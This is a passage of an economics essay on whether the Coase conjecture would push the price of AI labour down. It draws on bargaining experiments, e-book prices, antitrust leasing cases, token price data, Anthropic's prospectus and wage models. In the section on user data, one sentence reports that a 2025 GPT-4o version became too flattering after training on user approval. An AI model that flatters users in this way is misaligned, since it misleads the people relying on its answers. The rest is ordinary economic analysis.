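Proposers earned over a quarter less when they could make repeated offers. In these matches, they learned to offer more with experience, as the average first offer rose from 47 chips in the first match to 71 in the tenth.

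This is strong evidence that ordinary people understand why holding out is profitable. It is weaker evidence about how far a monopolist's price would fall, because an equal split gives both sides an obvious target. Many responders seem to have used it as a rule of thumb. When chips were equally valuable to both sides, 57 per cent of responders' first demands were for at least half, although a responder who cared only about money should have accepted slightly less. Customers of an AI company would have no such target, since few know what its services cost to supply or what other customers would pay.

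### Selling and renting in the laboratory

Buehler and colleagues, whose renting experiment showed that many buyers fail to hide a high value, also tested selling. Their 282 subjects formed 1,410 seller-buyer pairings, each lasting up to ten rounds. The good was worth 100 per round to 60 per cent of buyers and 50 to the rest, and δ was 0.6. Sellers either fixed all their prices at the start or set a price each round.

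The table compares the results with the theory. Prices for selling are opening prices, and those for renting are averages over all rounds. Profits from selling are discounted, while those from renting are simple totals, so they are not comparable with each other:

| | Predicted price | Actual price | Predicted profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling, with commitment | 250 | 203 | 150 | 30 |
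| Selling, without commitment | 174 | 214 | 134 | 27 |
| Renting, with commitment | 100 | 65 | 600 | 385 |
| Renting, without commitment | 50, then 100 in the last round | 60 | 510 | 337 |

When the good was for sale, commitment made no statistically significant difference to profit. But the theory predicts that lack of commitment lowers profit by only about a tenth at this discount factor, and sellers in both versions earned a fifth of the predicted profit. They earned so little because deals took so long. Without commitment, sales to high-value buyers took five rounds on average, and money received in round five was worth only 13 per cent as much as in round one.

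Buyers looked ahead. Without commitment, 72 per cent of high-value buyers held out for a price that a low-value buyer would pay, and on average they gained more than twice as much as the others. Sellers who steadily moved their price towards that level earned 45, while the rest earned less than 5. The sellers chose their own strategies, so the difference may partly reflect skill.

The results for renting more clearly supported Hart and Tirole's view that a seller who rents to customers it recognises needs to be able to commit to future prices. Sellers who could commit earned 14 per cent more than those who couldn't, close to the predicted 18 per cent. Yet sellers who always kept or raised the price after a buyer accepted a price above 50 earned less than those who sometimes lowered it. An AI company that raised a bank's price after every sign of heavy use might also earn less.

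### E-books

Groseclose and Tabarrok ran one of the first tests of the Coase conjecture on a real market, which Tabarrok summarises in a Marginal Revolution post. Their paper, *A Test of the Coase Conjecture Using Prices of Electronic Books*, uses the prices of public-domain e-books to estimate marginal cost. If Coase were right, the price of a copyrighted e-book would fall to that level almost immediately, and nearly everyone who wanted the book would buy it in the first period. They found that prices start well above marginal cost, sales continue for many periods, and prices sometimes rise again. Tabarrok thinks this decisively rejects the conjecture, and he points out that if the conjecture held generally, many patents and copyrights would be almost worthless.

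E-books are a good test in several ways. They last, cost little to supply and are hard to resell, and sellers can change their prices quickly. But they may not meet Coase's assumption that no new buyers arrive, because people keep discovering old books.

Wiley and colleagues explain how a steady flow of new buyers can keep the price high. Suppose 100 new customers arrive every year, of whom 25 value a book at 100 and 75 value it at 20. If those who don't buy lose interest within the year, the seller earns 2,500 a year by charging 100 and only 2,000 by charging 20. The calculation is the same every year, so the seller has no reason to cut the price and nobody gains by waiting.

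If the low-value customers stay interested, they accumulate. In the second year, 75 are left from the first, so a price of 20 would attract 175 customers and bring in 3,500. The seller may then hold a sale and raise the price again for the next year's arrivals. High-value customers who expect a sale soon will wait for it, so part of Coase's problem remains. Occasional sales would also make prices fall and then rise, as e-book prices do.

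Another complication is that the copyright holder does not always set the price. In 2010 five of the six largest publishers adopted contracts that let them set retail prices for e-books (De los Santos and Wildenbeest, 2017, *E-book Pricing and Vertical Restraints*). The American government sued them in 2012, and the settlement stopped them from interfering with retailers' prices. A retailer that sells thousands of titles may price each one with the rest of its business in mind, so its prices don't necessarily show what a monopolist over a single book would do.

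The e-book study therefore shows that durability, low costs and quick price changes do not by themselves force a price down to cost, but it can't show which of Coase's other assumptions failed. Groseclose's preferred explanation is that readers who don't buy a book turn to something else and never come back. Laboratory evidence has since cast doubt on that explanation.

Chang, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining*, compared bargaining with and without an alternative that buyers could take at any time. Sellers earned substantially less when the alternative existed, although Board and Pycia's reasoning implies that they should earn more. Low-value buyers left immediately, as predicted. But many sellers seemed unsure that these buyers had gone and cut the price sharply after a rejection, so some of the remaining buyers gained by waiting.

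In an extra experiment where sellers could make only one offer, their average price was close to the most profitable one. They evidently understood how to set a price, and went wrong only when they had to work out which buyers were still in the market. Chang and colleagues' results weaken Groseclose's explanation for e-books but don't rule it out, because publishers have much more experience and sales data than these subjects had.

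### Nvidia and its old chips

The market for AI chips is a test of Coase's argument closer to the case of AI labour. *Photons = Tokens* describes Nvidia's competition with the millions of chips it has already sold as Coase's problem "in its purest form", but also puts Nvidia's 2024 gross margin at nearly 75 per cent.

The paper attributes this to the shortage of chips, and predicts that margins will shrink once supply catches up and more used chips are sold. Rapid growth in demand may matter just as much. Much of the new demand comes from data centres that didn't exist a year before, and a price cut to attract customers who held back last year would also reduce what the new ones pay.

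Limited electricity may also weaken competition from old chips. According to *Photons = Tokens*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that rival chips would be too expensive even if they were free, because a data centre with limited power earns more from chips that produce more per watt. The paper reaches the opposite conclusion about Nvidia's old chips, since customers have already paid for them and are reluctant to replace them.

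That is reasonable where a data centre has power to spare. But if power is the limit, and a new chip produces five times as much as an old one with the same electricity, keeping the old chip means giving up four-fifths of what that electricity could produce. The old chip is no better a deal than a free chip from a rival, and the customer may pay a high price to replace it.

Nvidia's margin shows that a seller of durable goods can charge far more than they cost to make. But it is an imperfect test of the conjecture, because Nvidia has competitors and its overall margin doesn't show how the price of a particular chip changes over its life.

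### Orders to sell: United Shoe, IBM and Xerox

If renting protects a monopolist from Coase's problem, a government could try to lower the price by making the firm sell its product. American authorities acted against lease-only policies in three well-known cases, though not for Coase's reasons.

The United Shoe Machinery Corporation had more than 75 per cent of the American market for shoemaking machines. It offered 178 of its 342 types of machine, including the most important ones, only on lease. Leases ran for ten years and required a factory to use United's machine to its full capacity. United enforced this clause when the factory did the work on a competitor's machine instead. In 1953 Judge Charles Wyzanski ruled that United's leasing broke antitrust law because it made it hard for competitors to win customers. He ordered United to offer its machines for sale, limit leases to five years,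 drop the full-capacity clause and charge separately for repairs.

IBM agreed in a 1956 settlement with the Justice Department to offer its computers for sale. The Federal Trade Commission's 1975 settlement with Xerox listed the company's lease-only policy among its violations.

The legal scholar Richard Posner criticised Wyzanski's reasoning but suggested in 1976 that Coase had supplied a better argument for the ban. A lease-only policy might let a monopolist charge a monopoly price for a durable good.

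Wiley and colleagues reply that an order to offer machines for sale would not have this effect. As long as many high-value customers lease, a cut in the sale price leads them to cancel their leases and buy, so the firm still loses by cutting it. Customers also have reason to prefer leasing, because anyone who buys at a high price loses money if the price later falls. The more customers lease, the less reason the firm has to lower its price. A court could make buying more attractive by fixing a low sale price, but it would then have to regulate the firm much like an electricity company.

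By Coase's reasoning, only a complete ban on leasing would work. Carl Kaysen, an economist who served as Wyzanski's law clerk, recommended one. Wyzanski decided against it after reading his draft opinion to his wife. She asked why a customer who wanted to lease shouldn't be able to if the terms were equivalent, and he had no answer.

IBM's customers had that choice, and most of them kept renting, as Wiley and colleagues' argument predicts. But this doesn't show that the mechanism in their argument kept IBM's prices high. Customers may have preferred not to own expensive machines that would soon be out of date.

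United's lease terms also suggest that it did not lease for Coase's reasons. Leasing solves his problem best when leases are short, because the firm then soon bears the cost of any price cut. A ten-year lease is much closer to a sale. United once shortened its leases to seven years, then lengthened them to ten at its customers' request. A firm that relied on leasing to keep its price high would have resisted the longer leases. By the same logic, Wyzanski's five-year limit would have strengthened a monopoly of the kind Coase described.

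Wiley and colleagues think a complete ban would do more harm than good. It would encourage firms to make goods that wear out quickly, reduce the profit that patents are meant to provide, and take away an arrangement that lets customers avoid risk and gives the manufacturer a reason to maintain quality. They also doubt that many markets need such a ban. Coase's problem requires a burst of demand for something long-lasting, but such bursts usually come with new technology, which soon becomes obsolete. In 1972 an engineer could expect a slide rule to last a lifetime, but by 1973 calculators had destroyed the market for slide rules.

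That last argument fits AI models fairly well. If a regulator ordered an AI monopolist to sell copies of its weights as well as inference, many customers would probably keep paying by the token, because they own no suitable computers or expect a better model soon. The order could still lower prices if buyers of the weights were free to sell inference to others. A few cloud companies could then compete with the monopolist, and most customers would not need to buy a copy. The monopolist would foresee this and ask a very high price for each copy, so the regulator would still have to set prices.

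## Is there a monopoly to constrain? Rivals and AI prices so far

A government would have little reason to make an AI company sell its weights if competitors already kept the company's price down. Some scholars think competitors will continue to keep prices down, and that no AI company will ever be in the position of Coase's landowner. Others expect the number of sellers to fall towards one unless somebody intervenes.

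### The case for a natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two could. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that AI fits this description, because training a model costs a lot and answering one more query costs little. A firm with more customers spreads the cost of training over more sales, so a small rival has higher average costs. Narechania also argued that the first product on the market collects data from its users before rivals can, uses the data to improve, and so attracts more users. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), found fierce competition among the leading companies but warned that economies of scale could concentrate the market later.

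Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. They describe a market in which a company spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on inference and takes in over $10 billion, figures loosely based on OpenAI's. Strictly speaking, that market is still a natural monopoly, since two firms would spend $2 billion on training where one would spend $1 billion. But prices depend on whether the second firm could recover its training costs.

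Suppose a lone firm would make $5 billion before paying for training, demand falls linearly as the price rises, and each firm decides how much to supply. Two firms would make about $2.2 billion each, three would make $1.25 billion each, and four would make $0.8 billion each. If training costs each firm between $0.8 billion and $1.25 billion, three firms could pay for it, but four would all lose money. With three firms, the price would exceed marginal cost by half as much as it would under a monopoly. If training cost each firm $3 billion, the market could support only one firm.

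Very fierce competition leaves room for even fewer firms. If two firms sell identical models and undercut each other until the price equals the cost of inference, neither can pay for training, however little training costs. A second firm that expects this will stay out. Rivals can therefore hold the price down for long only if something weakens the competition between them, such as differences between their models. Goldstein and Salib think such differences exist, because some customers prefer one model's manner and others prefer another's skill at programming.

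The strongest argument for a future monopoly may be that AI could speed up its own development. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic made such self-improvement the core of the business plan in its prospectus, published in October before it sold shares, and claimed that it would lose to its rivals without it. At today's pace, a follower four months behind the leader is at little disadvantage. If the leader's research went four times as fast, the same lag would equal sixteen months of today's progress.

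### Followers that spend much less

Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that rivals can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better open-weight model, for just over $5 million. DeepSeek's figure excludes the cost of the research behind the model, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure does too, and that others can now use DeepSeek's method without repeating the research.

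They give two reasons to expect more of this. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two. The returns to extra computing also diminish steeply. If ten times the computing cut a model's errors by 10 per cent, a follower using a tenth of the leader's computing would make only 11 per cent more errors.

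They also doubt that user data gives the leader much of an advantage. AI companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This requires well-designed practice problems more than it requires millions of users. Training on users' approval can also do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became too flattering.

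User data could matter more once AI does whole jobs. Goldstein and Salib accept that an AI learning an electrician's work might need to practise in real buildings. *Up the Stack* points out that records of how AI agents did a company's work could help train better agents. Most companies have so far refused to share these records, but one willing company in each industry might provide enough.

A monopolist that kept its best model in-house could also make it harder for rivals to catch up than it has been so far, since DeepSeek and others developed their models while several leading companies were selling access to theirs.

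### Inference as a commodity

In *Up the Stack*, Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur expect inference to become cheap even if only a few companies can supply the best models. When two firms sell the same thing, each can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls until it equals marginal cost. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit. Most markets don't work this way, but Narayanan and Kapur think inference comes unusually close. At least three companies sell models that perform similarly, customers can compare them on hundreds of public tests, and routing software makes it easy to switch.

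They also looked at six older industries that needed huge investments: railways, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chip making. In the first four, the companies that built the capacity mostly ended up with thin margins. Airlines, for example, typically keep 2 to 4 per cent of their revenue as profit. Cloud companies did better by making it costly for customers to leave, and the chip maker TSMC did better by becoming nearly the only supplier of the most advanced chips. But Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan's at Princeton, thinks regulation kept the profits of railways, electricity and telecoms low.

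Thin margins would not pay for the data centres now planned. Narayanan and Kapur cite projections of $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment by the early 2030s. To earn that back in five years at a 5 per cent net margin, the industry would need annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion. The higher figure is about a quarter of current world output. Goldstein and Salib imagine a much larger economy in 2045, in which four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion a year and keep 1 per cent of it, or $100 billion, as profit.

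Narayanan and Kapur consider a monopoly unlikely, and think it highly implausible that self-improving AI will put one company far ahead. They expect AI companies to try to escape competition by selling finished products and "digital workers" that build up knowledge of a customer's business. A customer could replace an AI model in an afternoon, but would find it much harder to replace an AI that had worked in its accounts department for three years. AI companies could then compete intensely for new customers but face little competition for existing ones.

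### How alternatives cap the price

A firm can be the only seller of the best AI and still have to compete with other ways of getting the work done. Suppose a person does a job for $60 an hour. The monopolist's AI does the same amount of work in an hour and costs $3 to run. Anyone can spend $2 an hour to run an open-weight model that does 70 per cent as much in that time. Assume customers can switch freely, neither AI needs supervision, and the wage stays the same.

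If the open model is merely slower, a customer can run it for longer. An hour's work then takes about an hour and 26 minutes and costs $2.86. The monopolist can't charge more than that, and since its own AI costs $3 an hour to run, it can't make a profit. It can profit only if the open model does less than two-thirds as much work per hour as its own AI.

The result is very different if the open model does 70 per cent of the tasks in the job well and can't do the others however long it runs. The customer then has to pay $2 for the open model and $18 for a person to do the rest. The monopolist can charge up to $20 for the full hour's work and make $17. The table shows how both ceilings rise as the open model gets worse:

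| Share of the work the open model does in an hour | Highest price if it is merely slower | Highest price if it can't do the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.22 | $8 |
| 70% | $2.86 | $20 |
| 50% | $4 | $32 |
| 20% | $10 | $50 |
| None | $60 | $60 |

In the case with the $20 ceiling, the monopolist would earn slightly more by pricing the tasks separately. It would leave the easy ones to the open model and charge nearly $60 an hour for the others, for which the only alternative is a human worker. The customer's total bill would fall by two-thirds, but the work that only the monopolist's AI can automate would still cost about as much as a human worker. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that in today's market, a company can charge monopoly prices only for what its best model can do and no open-weight model can.

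The monopolist may want to charge less than the ceiling. If the most that customers would pay for an hour's work is spread evenly from $0 to $60, the static monopoly price is $31.50. The human wage then has no effect on the price, but an open model that is slower but otherwise as good lowers it if it does more than about 6 per cent as much work per hour as the monopolist's model.

Switching costs raise the ceiling on the monopolist's price. Suppose a customer needs 10,000 hours of work a year and would have to spend $200,000 to move it to the open model. At 10 per cent interest, that is equivalent to $20,000 a year, or $2 an hour. If the open model can do the same work but gets only 70 per cent as much done per hour, the ceiling rises from $2.86 to $4.86, and the monopolist can make a profit. Customers who expect this will ask for a discount before they commit.

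If AI pushes wages down, the ceiling they set on its price falls too. In Board and Pycia's bargaining model, a buyer's alternative limits the price a monopolist can charge but also helps the monopolist avoid cutting it further.

### What AI has cost so far

AI prices have fallen very fast. Demirer and colleagues report that the price of a given level of ability has dropped roughly a thousandfold. For models about as good as GPT-4, this took two years, an average fall of 25 per cent a month. By comparison, deregulation cut the price of long-distance phone calls by about 90 per cent over 15 years. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* (2026) reports a slower fall for GPT-4's level of ability, of about 90 per cent in the first 16 months, or 13 per cent a month. Both falls are far too large to be explained by how prices are measured.

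In a passage reproduced in the blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall in prices to smaller models that do the same work, more efficient hardware and software, and competition. They do not say how much each contributed.

The thousandfold fall is in the price of the cheapest model of a given quality, which can be a different model at each date, so it does not mean that companies cut the prices of their existing models that much. In their earlier working paper, Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale. Weighted by usage, closed models changed price in 0.9 per cent of weeks and open-weight models in 10.5 per cent. New closed models often cost about the same as the ones they replaced, but not always. Goldstein and Salib mention that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3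 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5.

The average price customers paid hardly changed, because many of them moved to better models. On OpenRouter, it stayed close to $1 per million input tokens during 2025, while the price of output moved between about $2 and $4.

Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with the same test scores. Dubach (2026) reports in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that in March an open Qwen model costing $0.10 per million input tokens matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cost $3, on some tests. Yet closed models kept more than half of OpenRouter's usage throughout 2025. The open share rose from about 25 per cent in January to 45 per cent in August, then fell to 25 per cent by December.

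Closed models cost ten times as much as open ones yet keep most of the market, so test scores can't capture everything customers care about. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests miss some differences in ability, or that customers worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand. Today's open models may be like the ones in the example above that can't do part of the job, in which case the price ceiling they set is much higher than their own price.

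Prices fell again in 2026. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) uses data from American businesses that manage their spending through Ramp, a financial technology company. Its index of the price businesses actually paid fell from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September, a drop of 41 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced price cuts in the weeks before. Some customers had also moved to cheaper models from the same companies, and the most advanced models' share of tokens had fallen from a peak of 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent. At most 6.4 per cent of the businesses that paid for AI used open models.

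The best models still cost much more than this average. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The average is lower probably because many tokens are stored text billed at a discount, and because customers use cheaper models for routine work.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's prospectus gives a first detailed look at what a leading AI company earns. Sacra, a research firm, calculates that Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48 cents in the second. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

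The spending includes more than the cost of serving customers, so this is not a gross margin. The title of an article by Palazzolo, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a much higher figure. An 85 per cent margin leaves 15 cents of each dollar of revenue for costs, so those costs must exclude most of the computing in Sacra's figure, presumably including the computing used for training. If they include only the cost of serving customers, Anthropic charges between six and seven times that cost.

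A price that far above marginal cost could reflect monopoly power, or it could reflect competition in which several companies spend heavily on new models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI industry, says Anthropic has pricing power. But according to Sacra, the company still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of 2026. This is roughly what we would expect under that kind of competition, because each company would charge well above the cost of inference and spend the difference on research and training. A monopolist with the same margin could keep much more of it, because it would not have to spend as much to stay ahead.

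The prospectus also suggests how a slump in demand could push prices down. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at about $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these commitments with customers who can leave at any time. Once a company has promised to pay for computers whether or not it uses them, serving another customer on an idle one costs it almost nothing. If demand fell short, several companies in this position could cut prices a long way before any of them preferred to leave its computers idle.

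About 11,900 customers brought in 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, an average of roughly $2.2 million each. Another 40 million brought in the rest, an average of about $230 each. The large customers are few enough for Anthropic to negotiate with individually, so much of its revenue may depend on discounts that don't appear in any price list.

### How a monopolist would charge for tokens

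The examples so far have mostly assumed one price per token. In *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) show that a monopolist could earn more by offering a menu of plans with different token budgets.

Each customer has many tasks, and the firm doesn't know what any of them is worth. Bergemann and colleagues show that a single number can still describe how keen a customer is, if extra tokens bring diminishing returns at the same rate in every task. When the benefit of a task grows with the square root of the tokens used on it, that number is the square root of the average squared value of the customer's tasks. A customer with a few very valuable tasks therefore counts as keener and will buy more tokens than one whose tasks are all equally valuable, even if the average value is the same.

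To see what the best menu looks like, suppose that X million tokens are worth 20k√X dollars to a customer, where k measures how keen the customer is and runs evenly from 0 to 1. A million tokens cost the firm $1 to supply. By Bergemann and colleagues' formulas, the firm offers plans like these:

| Customer's keenness, k | Tokens in the plan | Price of the plan | Price per million tokens | Tokens the customer would buy at cost |
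|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | $150 | $1.50 | 100 million |
| 0.75 | 25 million | $62.50 | $2.50 | 56 million |
| 0.6 | 4 million | $22 | $5.50 | 36 million |
| 0.5 or less | None | – | – | Up to 25 million |

The firm makes the small plans expensive and includes few tokens in them so that keen customers won't choose them. The keenest customer gets as many tokens as under perfect competition, while half of all customers get none. The firm could present the largest plan as a $50 fee plus $100 worth of tokens at cost.

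The menu is much more profitable than a single price per token, which in this example would be $2:

| | Profit per potential customer | Average gain to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens at cost | $0 | $33.33 |
| Single price of $2 per million | $8.33 | $16.67 |
| Best menu of plans | $16.67 | $8.33 |

Total gains are $25 in both of the last two rows, but the menu moves half of the customers' share to the firm.

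AI subscriptions look something like this. Anthropic's plans run from $20 a month to $200 for Max 20x, which offers about twenty times the usage for ten times the price. The published price for software developers, by contrast, is the same for every token. Toulouse School of Economics interprets this as a sign that companies are putting growth ahead of short-term profit, since a constant price per token can maximise the total value to customers and the firm. But it does so only if the price is close to marginal cost. In the example, a constant price of $2 is twice marginal cost and wastes a quarter of the possible gains. If Anthropic charges six times what inference costs, its constant price is not evidence that it is putting growth first. A simpler explanation is that if developers were offered a menu of plans, marketplaces could undermine it by buying the largest plan and reselling the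 tokens.

*The Economics of Large Language Models*, a set of slides by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, considers a leading firm that competes with an open-weight model sold at cost by many providers. The least keen customers use only the open model. Those in the middle buy from the leading firm, which has to give them enough tokens that they don't want to top up with the open model. The firm chooses the keenest customers' budgets as if the open model didn't exist. Competition from open models therefore helps customers in the middle most directly. A leading firm can lose its least keen customers and still earn a large profit from the others.

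The theory assumes that the firm can commit to its menu. In the example, half of customers have bought nothing, and the firm could make money by offering them a cheaper plan. With monthly subscriptions, it has a reason not to, because some existing customers would switch to the cheaper plan the next month. If it sold large token budgets that lasted for years, it would have no such reason, and customers could expect better offers later.

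### Telling the causes of a price fall apart

A fall in AI prices could come from Coase's mechanism, from lower costs, from competition, or from companies charging little at first to win customers. Each would leave different traces:

| Cause | Price of an existing model | Margin | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coase's mechanism | Falls after launch, even if costs and rivals stay the same | Shrinks | Customers put off buying, and the least keen buy last |
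| Lower costs | Falls as computing gets cheaper | Stays steady or grows | Open models of a similar size get cheaper too |
| Competition | Falls when a rival releases a good model | Shrinks | The largest cuts are for work the rival can do |
| Winning customers | Starts low and rises later | Small or negative at first | Discounts go to new customers, who later find it hard to leave |

Prices up to the end of 2025 show little sign of Coase's mechanism in its simplest form. A company that sold first to the customers willing to pay most, and then to those who would pay less, would keep cutting the price of its current model, but most closed models kept their launch price. This fits the view that renting removes the temptation to cut prices, but doesn't prove it, because a company can effectively lower its price by releasing a better model at the old price.

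A company's new releases compete with its own earlier models. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released a new version of Sonnet, its mid-range model, most of the usage came from earlier versions of Sonnet and little from other companies' models. Unlike Coase's landowner, who gives up the land he sells, Anthropic still controlled its earlier models.

Lower costs are, in principle, easier to separate from the rest. Competition among providers should keep the prices of open-weight models close to cost, so they could serve as a measure of it, as public-domain books did in Groseclose and Tabarrok's study. If the prices of closed models fell faster than those of comparable open ones, the margins on closed models would be shrinking. The comparison is rough because companies keep the size of their closed models secret.

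The accounts provide a little evidence. Computing took a larger share of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when the company also cut some of its prices. That alone would fit either competition or Coase's mechanism, but Anthropic attributes most of the change to the cost of computing, which would have reduced its margin even at constant prices.

To detect prices set low to win customers, we would need to know how much each kind of customer costs to serve. Narayanan and Kapur describe AI subscriptions as subsidised and below cost, which is possible even if the company selling them makes a large margin on tokens sold to developers. A later price rise would be better evidence that the low prices were meant to win customers, since Coase's mechanism only pushes prices down.

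Competition is the hardest cause of AI price falls to rule out, because every large fall so far has happened with rivals close behind. GPT-4, which led the market for about a year from early 2023, is the closest to an exception. Prices across the market fell sharply between the middle of that year and early 2024, but open-weight models also began to multiply in July 2023, and inference costs were falling. To say why even GPT-4's price changed, we would need to know what it cost to run and what OpenAI expected its rivals to release next.

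## Would a low price spread power as well as access?

If AI labour became cheap, more people could use it, but the low price would not determine who keeps the gains or who controls the AI. A monopolist could serve everyone and keep all the gains. It could also leave most of the gains to its customers and still decide who may use the AI and for what.

### Serving everyone and leaving them nothing

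Suppose again that customers' values run evenly from 0 to 1 and supply is free. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price sets it at 1/2 and leaves out half the market. If it could tell customers with values above 1/2 from the rest, it would charge the first group 1/2 and the second 1/4. With more information, it could divide customers into ten groups of equal size, or charge each one exactly what the AI is worth to them:

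| | Share of customers served | Average price paid | Firm's profit | Customers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price for everyone | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Two groups | 75% | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.156 |
| Ten groups | 95% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.046 |
| A separate price for each customer | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Price equal to marginal cost | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Customers gain slightly when the firm can tell only two groups apart, because some people who could not afford the single price can now buy. As the firm learns more, more people get the AI but their total gain shrinks. In the fourth row, everyone has the AI but nobody is better off for it, even though a quarter of customers pay less than 0.25. Neither wide use nor some very low prices would therefore show that customers were doing well.

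Crane (2024), in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, expects AI to make firms much better at working out what people want without relying on prices. An AI monopolist would also see much of its customers' work, so it would know them better than all but a few sellers ever have. Customers could still hide how much they value the AI, so the firm might never reach the fourth row. But with ten groups, it already collects about 90 per cent of the AI's total value to customers.

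### Cheap AI and the power to refuse it

Suppose a company needs 10,000 hours of accounting a year. People would do it for $60 an hour, and the monopolist's AI can do it at a cost to the monopolist of $1 an hour. If the monopolist charges $55 an hour, the company saves $50,000 a year by using the AI and the monopolist makes a profit of $540,000. Cutting the company off would therefore hurt the monopolist far more than the company.

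A low price can give a monopolist more power over its customers. At a price of $5, the company saves $550,000 a year and the monopolist earns only $40,000, so the monopolist can threaten the company with a large loss at little cost to itself. The threat is even stronger if the company has dismissed its accountants and would have to find new ones.

Whether a low price spreads power depends on why the price is low. If several companies compete to sell similar AI, a customer that one of them refuses can go to another. If a monopolist has to sell permanent copies of its model cheaply, for the reason Coase gave, buyers with their own computers can keep using those copies even if the monopolist objects. But if one firm rents out its AI cheaply, perhaps because a regulator has capped the price, customers depend on that firm's willingness to serve them.

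Carvalho (2025) warns in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that the owners of leading models could punish people and organisations by denying them access. They could also secretly make a customer's AI work badly, which the customer might struggle to detect or prove. Anthropic showed that a seller can do this when it placed a hidden limit on Fable 5's help with AI research. The limit was a safeguard, not a punishment, and Anthropic made it visible after an outcry. A monopolist would have less reason to give way, because its customers would have no other seller to switch to.

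A provider that runs the model can also read what customers send it, unless a contract or technical barrier prevents this. AI companies already look for signs that customers are training rival models. A low price could make such monitoring more revealing, since customers would use the model for more of their work.

Governments can use the owner's control too. When Anthropic took two models offline in June 2026 because of an American directive, customers lost access regardless of what they had been paying.

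### Would AI labour be expensive or cheap?

For workers, much depends on what AI labour costs. One textbook principle suggests that AI labour will stay expensive, because skilled workers have always found new valuable things to do. Another suggests that it will get cheaper, like other manufactured goods.

The two principles can both be right about the direction of change. New uses for AI increase demand while new chips and data centres increase supply, and the price at any moment depends on which is growing faster. If AI can also build the chips, data centres and robots it needs, neither demand nor supply has an obvious limit, and the economy could more than double every year. That contradicts a third principle, based on long experience, that economies grow much more slowly, so at least one of the three must be wrong.

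A monopolist could hold back supply, which might keep AI labour expensive even if it were cheap to produce and the economy were growing slowly.

### Wages when AI is cheap

In Restrepo's model of a competitive economy, wages end up tied to the cost of computing. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero because computing keeps growing while the number of people does not. If AI systems could do 99 times as much work as all people together, wages would make up at most 1 per cent of income.

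Total wages in the model never fall below their level before AI. Restrepo imagines a representative group of workers moving to a zone without AI, where they would produce things as before and earn their old wages. If wages elsewhere were lower, the move would raise total output, which is impossible because a competitive market already produces as much as it can.

The argument has limits because the zone would need land and energy, and the AI economy would compete for both. The result also applies only to workers as a group, so some of them can still lose a lot. Wages can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only certain workers could do. If a shortage of computers slows automation, workers have time to move into other tasks and wages change gradually.

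These workers might benefit if a monopolist kept the price of AI high, because employers would have less reason to replace them with it.

### How workers can lose twice

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, show that workers can lose when cheap AI arrives and lose again when its price goes up. They model a small country that buys AI from a foreign supplier. One part of its economy can use AI and the other cannot. If we think of these as office services and care work, the "double harm" happens like this:

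1. Office firms adopt AI and stop employing less skilled workers.
2. Those workers move into care work. Each extra worker there adds less than the one before, so their wage falls.
3. The supplier raises the price of AI. Office firms either use AI or don't, and it is still cheaper than going back to their old methods, so they rehire nobody. They raise their own prices instead.
4. Some office firms close, which leaves customers with less choice, and more of the country's income goes abroad.

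Suppose a clerk earned $800 a week and spent half of it on office services and the rest on other things. After AI arrives, the clerk becomes a carer and earns $640. If cheap AI lowers the price of office services by 30 per cent, the clerk's old purchases cost $680, which is $40 more than the new wage. If the supplier then raises its price so that office services are only 5 per cent cheaper than before AI, the same purchases cost $780. With the wage still at $640, the former clerk is now $140 short.

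The second loss is not inevitable. When AI becomes more expensive, office firms produce less and some of their skilled staff move into care work. This can raise the less skilled workers' wage if carers need skilled colleagues, but both groups lose if skilled people can replace carers. A large enough price rise would also lead office firms to abandon AI and hire people again, but the supplier would have no reason to raise the price that much.

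Lower wages also limit what the supplier can charge, because it has to compete with the cheap labour its own product has created.

Another important assumption is that the AI supplier's profits leave the country. Athey and Scott Morton think this is also a useful approximation for a country that has its own AI company but where few people share in its profits. If most citizens shared in those profits, a higher AI price would do less harm.

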